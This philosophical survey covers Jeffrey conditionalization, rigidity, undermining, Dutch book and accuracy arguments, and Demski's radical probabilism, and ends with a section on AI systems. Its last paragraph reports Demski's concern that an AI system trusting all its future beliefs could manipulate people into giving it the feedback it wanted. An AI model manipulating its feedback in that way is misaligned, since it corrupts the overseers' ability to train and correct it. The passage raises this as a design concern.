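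Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, describes the kind of person for whom red and not red would be the right partition. An experience makes this person, Sophia, more confident that a sock is red and has no other effect on her. She has no opinion about whether her eyes, a friend's testimony or a lapse of reason made her more confident, so she has no reason to reconsider when she hears about the lighting. If she does think that she saw the sock, the experience changed more than her confidence about its colour, and she needs a finer partition. Huber concludes that undermining may limit where the rule applies but does not make it invalid.

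Lydia McGrew argues that Weisberg is wrong to demand that one update be rigid for everything. In *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014), she recommends applying the rule to particular propositions instead of a person's whole set of beliefs. You could use red and not red to work out the bean's likely flavour, and something else for the lighting. This fits the fact that rigidity can hold for one hypothesis and fail for another, but it causes a problem when more evidence arrives. Conditioning on the tint requires a joint probability for tint and colour, which someone who updated only the flavour has not worked out. They must either have foreseen that lighting would matter or go back to the original experience.

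Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, divides learning from experience into two stages. Experience first changes the probabilities of some propositions directly, and Jeffrey's rule then carries those changes to the rest. Rigidity constrains only the second stage, so the first can make two previously independent propositions dependent. In his example, a bicycle looks green to a father who may have taken a drug that distorts colours. The cells should be conjunctions, such as "green and drugged" and "green and not drugged". Experience gives these conjunctions new probabilities, which can make having taken the drug evidence against the bicycle being green. Jeffrey had already proposed using conjunctions as cells when an experience affects several propositions at once.

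Unlike Jeffrey, Miller thinks the rule applies to all learning from perception, provided the cells of the partition are conjunctions of the right kind. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, likewise argues that the proper partition captures the direct impact of the evidence and leaves room for undermining. He notes that the rule's range would be severely limited if it could not handle evidence open to undermining.

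These replies refute the claim that Jeffrey's rule forbids undermining. They do less to answer another of Weisberg's complaints, that the rule does not specify which partition or inputs to use. McGrew concedes that this problem becomes more pressing once background information matters so much. In the bean example, the probabilities of the four cells came from the chances of looking red, by Bayes' theorem, so there was nothing left to compute about the tint with Jeffrey's rule. Miller openly accepts that much of what is interesting about undermining happens before the rule applies. Each further yes-or-no underminer, such as a drug or an eye disease, can also double the number of cells.

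Jeffrey was content to leave the inputs to trained skill, as he did with the pathologist. The philosopher David Christensen objected in 1992 that this leaves an important part of justification outside the theory. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what one wants from the rule. Carrying a skilled judgment over to other beliefs doesn't require a theory of that judgment, but Jeffrey doesn't explain how background beliefs should shape the judgment itself.

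### Two replacement rules

Dmitri Gallow and Jason Konek have each proposed a rule that gives such help. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, suggests that an experience often provides evidence only relative to a background theory. Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the colour. Where the experience provides evidence e if theory t is true, Gallow's basic rule is

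q(H) = Σ p(H|te) p(t), summed over the background theories t.

Sabeen began with a probability of 0.9 that the lighting was normal and 0.5 that the cube was red. Her new probability for red is (0.9)(1) + (0.1)(0.5) = 0.95, and it drops back to 0.5 if she learns of the trick lighting.

The basic rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories, and its results can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. In the bean example, it would leave the probability of tinted light at 0.1. The correct value is 0.17, because tinted light was more likely than normal light to make the bean look red. Gallow therefore extends the rule so that theories gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted the evidence they agree on. The person applies the extended rule to all the evidence so far at once, starting from their initial probabilities. In the later paper *Holistic Conditionalization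 and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, Miller replies that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's on a partition of conjunctions, and is rigid on that partition. Huber makes the same point about both versions of Gallow's rule. If they are right, Gallow has proposed a way of choosing the inputs to Jeffrey's rule, which Weisberg found missing, rather than a replacement for the rule.

Konek goes further in *The Art of Learning* with a rule he calls J-Kon. In his example, your left arm tingles and you fear a heart attack until someone points out that you have been leaning on your elbow for an hour. J-Kon has you estimate, for each possible world, the chance of having exactly that experience there, then multiply the world's old probability by this estimate and rescale. The "after the look" column in the bean table is calculated this way. The rule avoids the difficulty that Jeffrey raised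 about the voice on the record, because you need no prior opinion about the experience and can simply point to it ("that tingling") once it has happened.

J-Kon agrees with Jeffrey's rule when the estimated chances are equal within each cell and the differences between cells match the change that the experience produced. In Konek's example of a disagreement, the pathologist starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for islet cell carcinoma, ductal cell carcinoma and a benign tumour. As before, the slide moves her to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. But if she thinks the chances of an experience like that were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 for the three diagnoses, J-Kon puts her at 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8 instead. J-Kon corrects the first reaction that Jeffrey's rule accepts. The correction is only as good as her estimates, and a pathologist who cannot say what she noticed may have a poor idea of how often she would react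 that way. Konek says that people need only update as if they had made the estimates, which makes the rule less demanding but also harder to use as advice.

### Long runs of uncertain evidence

Taking reactions at face value can do more damage when there are many of them. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a microbiologist, Freya, who knows that her sample contains either strain A or strain B. Each part of the sample has a 75% chance of showing a certain characteristic if the strain is A, while every part shows it if the strain is B. The sample contains strain B. Freya inspects 40 different parts, and after each inspection she is 70% certain that the characteristic is present.

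Rigidity holds throughout, because the strain affects what she sees only through the characteristic. The evidence is also not misleading in Trpin's sense, since the characteristic is always present and she always thinks it more likely present than absent. Yet under Jeffrey's rule, her probability for strain A, the false hypothesis, rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one inspection, 0.8 after five and 0.99 after 40. Even if she starts out nearly sure of the truth, with a probability of 0.99 for strain B, two inspections lower it to 0.53.

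Before she first looks, Freya expects the characteristic with probability (0.5)(0.75) + (0.5)(1) = 0.875. Ending at 0.7 lowers her confidence in it, which favours strain A because only strain A allows the characteristic to be absent. The same thing happens at every later inspection, because her expectation can never drop below 0.75. Trpin proves that whenever the new probability of the evidence is no higher than its likelihood on any of the hypotheses, the rule favours the hypothesis that makes the evidence least likely, whatever the priors. If Freya were more than 75% certain at every inspection, she would end up divided between the two strains, and she would consider strain B more probable only if her certainty exceeded 87.5%.

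The problem also arises when her certainty varies. Trpin considers five possible strains, which give the characteristic likelihoods of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and lets her certainty alternate between 0.9 and 0.6. Her certainty averages 0.75, and after 250 inspections she is 99% sure of the strain with that likelihood, although the characteristic has been present every time. If her certainty varies at random between 0.7 and 0.8, she reaches the same false conclusion, but only after nearly 7,000 inspections.

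Trpin concludes that the rule gives too much weight to how certain a person feels and too little to the facts. The example supports a narrower diagnosis, which goes back to Carnap. Freya treats the instrument's contribution as her final opinion, which should also have included her knowledge that the characteristic is common in both strains. If 70% describes what the instrument alone suggests, it should enter as a likelihood ratio of 7:3. Each inspection then favours strain B by 7 to 6, since (0.75)(7) + (0.25)(3) = 6, and after 40 inspections her probability for strain B is about 0.998.

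Trpin considers a reply along these lines, that what a person takes from an observation should depend on what they already believe. Three people watch a die in poor light and have the same experience, which leaves each of them 50% certain that it landed on red. If one of them was already 99.9% sure that all its faces are red, it seems wrong for a murky glimpse to lower that person's confidence to 50%. Trpin finds the reply promising but worries that it makes the rule too flexible, because its defenders could blame any bad outcome on the inputs.

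The worry has some force against a vague appeal to background beliefs, but likelihood ratios limit what such an appeal can excuse. A glimpse that is equally likely whether the die shows red or blue has a ratio of 1:1, so it should leave all three people's probabilities unchanged. Similarly, if Freya can foresee that every inspection will leave her at 70% whatever is on the slide, the inspections carry no information and she should stay at 87.5%. Her present probability has to equal the average of her possible later ones, as Judy Benjamin's did, and it would not if they were all 70%.

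## Whether rational updates must be rigid

Coherence does not determine whether a rational person may ever update non-rigidly, because the laws of probability apply to old and new beliefs separately. Philosophers who think rationality requires rigidity have therefore appealed to something that links the two, such as money or accuracy.

### The betting argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. Brad Armendt in 1980 and Brian Skyrms in 1987 used Dutch books to defend Jeffrey's rule. As Trpin summarises the argument, anyone who departs from the rule when rigidity holds is open to a series of bets that they are sure to lose. Coherence alone already rules out such departures, so a Dutch book argument adds more when it supports rigidity itself.

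Suppose that your probability for E is 0.5 and your probability for H given E is 0.6. A bookie knows that tomorrow you will lower your probability for H given E to 0.5. Today the bookie sells you a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E turns out false. The bookie also offers you an even-money bet of 5 cents on E. Tomorrow the bookie buys the first bet back for 50 cents, which you return if E turns out false. You consider each deal fair when you accept it.

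| | If E is true | If E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H given E, bought at 60 cents and sold at 50 | −10 cents | 0 |
| Bet on E | +5 cents | −5 cents |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

The sure loss on a $1 stake is p(E) times the fall in the conditional probability. If the bookie knew the conditional probability would rise, they would buy first and sell later. The argument doesn't require you to become certain of E, so it also covers uncertain evidence.

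### The accuracy argument

Someone who never bets still has a reason to want accurate beliefs. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, ask which new beliefs a person should expect to be most accurate, judging by the old ones. They measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, which assigns 1 to the actual world and 0 to every other. By the lights of the prior p, the expected inaccuracy of a posterior q exceeds that of p itself by

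Σ (q(w) − p(w))², summed over the worlds w.

Suppose that an experience fixes the new probabilities of the cells and nothing else. To minimize the sum of the squared changes in the worlds' probabilities, a person must shift the probability of every world in a cell by the same amount. (If that would take a world's probability below zero, it gets zero and the other worlds in the cell share the remaining decrease.) Take a cell with two worlds, at 0.3 and 0.1, and a third world outside it at 0.6. The experience raises the cell from 0.4 to 0.6. Equal shifts give the two worlds 0.4 and 0.2, and the sum is 0.060. Jeffrey's rule gives them 0.45 and 0.15, and the sum is 0.065. Jeffrey's rule keeps the odds between the two worlds at 3:1, whereas the equal shift changes them to 2:1 and so is not rigid.

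Leitgeb and Pettigrew obtain Jeffrey's rule only by adding rigidity to the constraints. Only one posterior then satisfies the constraints, so accuracy plays no part in selecting it. They see rigidity as more objective in ordinary conditioning, where it follows from minimising expected inaccuracy over the worlds that the evidence leaves possible. When the evidence is uncertain, they doubt that any argument could show that people must always demand rigidity. They agree with Bradley that people sometimes should not demand it, because a change in one belief can be a reason to change a conditional belief.

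But their equal-shift rule is hard to accept as a replacement. In their own example, a distant figure is Paul (blond), Jeff (black-haired) or a woman called Taj, with prior probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A glimpse lowers the probability that the figure is a man from 5/6 to 1/2. The equal shift leaves Paul at 1/6 and Jeff at 1/3, so the odds on Jeff against Paul rise from 3:2 to 2:1, although the stated evidence does not distinguish between the two men. Relative entropy would have favoured the rigid posterior, so the result depends on the choice of distance measure.

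A more recent defence starts from the proposal in Gallow (2019), *Learning and value change*, that a learning experience makes it rational to value accuracy differently, and that this in turn justifies the new beliefs. Park (2025), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, extends the idea to uncertain evidence, arguing that after what he calls "Jeffrey partial learning", people should follow Jeffrey's rule or at least update rigidly. His measure of accuracy is not strictly proper, which means that coherent people need not expect their own beliefs to score better than all others. Park argues that the measure still does not permit changes of mind for no good reason. Even if he is right, his defence covers only one kind of learning, and a person must still judge whether a given experience was of that kind.

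### What the bookie has to know

Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of rational agency, thinks the betting argument proves less than it seems to. Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, a post expanded from a talk, sets out five assumptions behind what Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism, the view that every rational change of belief is a case of conditioning:

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
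2. Static rationality: its beliefs at any one time obey the laws of probability.
3. Empiricism: only observations, meaning propositions that the agent learns, give it reasons to change its beliefs.
4. Dogmatism of perception: once the agent has observed something, it is certain of it.
5. Rigidity: observing a proposition does not change the probabilities conditional on it.

An agent updates by conditioning if it becomes certain of what it observes and its probabilities conditional on that observation stay the same (rigidity). Empiricism rules out any other kind of change by requiring that beliefs change only in response to observations. Demski drops certainty, rigidity and empiricism. He keeps only dynamic belief, which lets beliefs change over time, and static rationality, which requires them to obey the probability axioms at each moment. In place of the dropped assumptions, he requires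 that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against the agent.

The betting argument for rigidity is itself a Dutch book, but Demski replies that it assumes the bookie knows in advance how you will update. A bookie who could not tell whether your 0.6 would become 0.5 or 0.7 would not know whether to sell you the first bet or buy it from you. If the bookie knows but you don't, your loss only shows that the bookie is better informed. Demski concludes that the argument requires rigidity only of people who know how they will update.

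### Fluid updates and logical uncertainty

Demski calls updates that are not rigid "fluid". He suggests that a person might already have decided to believe they were hallucinating if little green men landed in the yard. But if the same person saw a convincing proof that P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), they might not know what to think without considering it carefully.

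Demski attributes fluid updates mainly to thinking for longer. He is motivated by logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. People cannot always anticipate the result of a computation before they finish it, and he denies that learning by thinking reduces to conditioning on the computation's output. In his example, a heuristic indicates that some number is very likely to be prime. Someone who uses it then wants to know how to adjust their other beliefs, although they have not become certain of anything about the number.

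Suppose someone wonders whether 1009 is prime. They find no factor below 20 and raise their probability to 0.85. If they learn nothing else from the check, they can use Jeffrey's rule on the partition into "prime" and "not prime". Suppose they also gave 1011 a probability of 0.3 of being prime, given that 1009 is. They then notice that the digits of 1011 add up to 3, so 3 divides it, and the conditional probability drops to zero. This change violates rigidity, although they observed nothing new in the world. They could not have predicted the drop without adding up the digits, and by then they would already have made the change.

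The example also raises a problem for static rationality. In the usual theory, coherence requires certainty about every truth of arithmetic, so a coherent person could not learn anything about 1011 by thinking. Demski notes that beliefs in logical induction, his preferred theory, obey the probability laws only approximately. His strongest reason for allowing fluid updates therefore comes from agents who do not fully meet static rationality, one of the two assumptions he keeps. Demski is impressed that Jeffrey reached so many of the same conclusions without this motive.

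Demski also finds fluid updates in ordinary life. People lower a probability because they have been overconfident in similar cases, or come to distrust a theory after a run of surprises, even though they have no better one. He acknowledges that every such change is a Jeffrey update on a fine enough partition, but adds that there may be no point in seeing it that way.

### Planning a change that is not rigid

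Whether a person with a plan for updating must be rigid depends on the partition, although Demski's contrast suggests that they always must be. In the jelly bean example, half the beans in the bag are green. Before you look, you know that a mint-looking shade would raise your probability of mint given green from 1/2 to 2/3, and that a lime-looking shade would lower it to 1/3. The two shades are equally common among green beans. You have planned your whole response, and you know that your probability of mint given green will change if the bean is green. Yet the bookie cannot expect to profit from this. If they sell you a $1 bet on mint given green for 50 cents and later buy it back, you are as likely to gain 17 cents as to lose 17 cents.

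Suppose instead that you plan to move to 0.6 after a mint-looking shade and 0.3 after a lime-looking one. The average, 0.45, is below your present 0.5. The bookie can now sell you the bet at 50 cents and buy it back at 60 or 30, so you gain 10 cents or lose 20. An even-money bet of 15 cents on the lime-looking shade, with a refund if the bean is blue, turns both results into a loss of 5 cents. With a further bet on green, as in the first example, you lose 2.5 cents whatever the colour.

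The bets therefore require only that

p(H|E) = Σ p(r|E) q_r(H|E), summed over the possible responses r,

where q_r is the posterior after response r. This rules out a shift whose average, on the supposition that E is true, you can foresee. It implies rigidity if every response gives the same new conditional probability, as when you know in advance that 0.6 will become 0.5. Otherwise, the conditional probability can move in either direction as long as the possible movements balance.

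Your first plan is still rigid on the partition by shade. So Demski's claim is correct about the evidence a person has planned for, but it does not hold for every coarser partition they might use.

In the 2020 post, Demski gives a similar condition for an agent that will definitely learn whether E is true. Its current probability for H given E must equal the probability it now expects to assign to H later, supposing E is true. He does not prove this and says that it probably needs further conditions. In a footnote to *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), he says that conditional probabilities need only predict updates on average, but that an update you can anticipate perfectly must match them exactly. He adds that your own update may surprise you because you had not imagined the situation vividly enough, and that this is not inherently irrational.

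### Constraints in place of rigidity

Demski's theory allows almost any single update, provided that it does not raise a probability from zero. Its other constraints concern what the agent expects of its later beliefs and how those beliefs behave over time.

The first constraint is that an agent must expect no net change in its probabilities, the principle that caused trouble for Judy Benjamin and Freya. Demski proves it with a pair of bets. Suppose your probability for X is 0.5, but you expect it to be 0.4 next week on average. The bookie sells you a $1 bet on X for 50 cents, then pays you 40 cents for a promise to pay back next week's probability for X in dollars. Next week, you make that payment, and the bookie uses the money to buy back the bet on X. Those two payments cancel, so you have lost 10 cents.

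Another constraint is convergence, which requires beliefs to settle down eventually. If your probability for X keeps moving below 0.4 and above 0.6 forever, a bookie can repeatedly buy a bet on X from you at the low price and sell it back at the high one. This proof comes from logical induction, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that treats probabilities as market prices. The theory counts beliefs as defective if a trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk, and the profit need not be guaranteed. Demski says other versions of radical probabilism establish convergence in other ways.

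Ordinary conditioning can fail to converge even though it is always rigid. In Demski's example, a person considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The coin is actually fair. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between the hypotheses. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens infinitely often, the probabilities return to 1/2, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3. A defender of conditioning can reply that the person was certain the coin was not fair, so they had no reason to prepare for a fair one. Demski answers that the real world is too big to be among anyone's hypotheses, and that a good method should still behave well in it.

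Calibration is a similar constraint. If events you assign 80% probability happen 90% of the time, a bookie can bet with you at 85:15 and profit in the long run. The bookie risks some money, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense. It counts as one in logical induction, but Demski is unsure whether it does in other versions of the theory.

The last constraint is that you trust your own reasoning. Your present probability for X, conditional on your later probability for X being y, should be y. This implies that you expect no net change in your probability for X. Demski does not prove this constraint and warns that it is a bit too strong. It holds in a version of radical probabilism due to Skyrms if you give the later probability a positive chance of being y, but logical induction replaces it with a weaker condition.

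Demski also does not think that people should trust whatever they will come to believe. He would not trust beliefs produced by a psychedelic pill, because the pill interrupts the reasoning that he has grounds to trust. In a discussion of the post, he conceded that this distinction does not follow from his axioms and is his own interpretation of them. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he adds more ordinary exceptions, such as beliefs he held while drunk or exhausted, or what he will believe in a year about yesterday's lunch.

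These exceptions weaken the betting argument as well. A bookie who knows that you will forget what you had for lunch can profit from the change, but that does not mean you should be less sure today of what you had. Similarly, if you know that drink will lower your probability of H given E from 0.6 to 0.5, you can lose 5 cents without reasoning badly today. A sure loss shows that your earlier and later beliefs do not fit together, but it is a reason to avoid a foreseeable shift only if you endorse the reasoning behind both.

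### Certain observations in AI systems

Demski's post includes an imagined debate between Jeffrey and a dogmatic probabilist, who says that he would never design an AI to have uncertain observations. A commenter developed this objection, arguing that even if a camera is unreliable, the system can be certain that its inference program has received a particular message. It can then condition on having received the message and allow for camera faults when it calculates how likely that message was. The commenter compared this to a neighbour's phone call about a burglar alarm. Pearl would treat the call as virtual evidence about the alarm, but one can also condition on the call itself as an event, with the same result.

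Demski replied that the system would then have to model everything that affects which messages it receives. The usual theory also guarantees that the system learns well only if the real world is among its hypotheses. The commenter thought that modelling another faulty channel added only a little difficulty, but agreed that no practical system could include every relevant hypothesis. Demski admitted that he had not seen Jeffrey show how to do without a boundary between a reasoner and its inputs.

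The commenter's proposal seems workable for a camera whose faults engineers understand. But it addresses only the case for uncertain evidence, and Demski says that giving up rigidity and empiricism is more important. A system that is certain of every message can still change its conditional probabilities by thinking for longer. Demski explains that in logical induction, the new probabilities come from a calculation that balances many influences at once. The system generally has no earlier proposition about the result that it could have conditioned on.

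He also suggested using uncertain evidence in training. Programmers or teachers could give a system virtual evidence about any proposition, including abstract questions such as how to think about a problem. He thought that such feedback might matter for AI safety and would be hard to model in the classical theory. But virtual evidence is still rigid on its own partition. If a teacher gives a ratio of 3:1 against the proposition that an argument is sound, the system becomes less confident in the argument, but its probability for the conclusion given that the argument is sound stays the same.

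In 2025 Demski extended the comparison with a market by proposing that prediction and evidence differ only in degree. A trader with unlimited money who pushes the price of a proposition to 0 or 1 acts like an observation made with certainty. Traders with less money or a less extreme target price supply weaker evidence, and other traders can later overrule them. This account does not require conditional prices to stay fixed while other prices move.

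*Legitimate Deliberation* applies the question of trust to AI systems. If a system trusted all its future beliefs, it could manipulate people into giving it the feedback it wanted and then accept the result. Demski therefore wants systems to trust their later beliefs only to the extent that they expect to reach them by legitimate reasoning. His long list of features that might make reasoning legitimate includes logical validity, resistance to Dutch books and a record of success in similar cases, but not rigidity.
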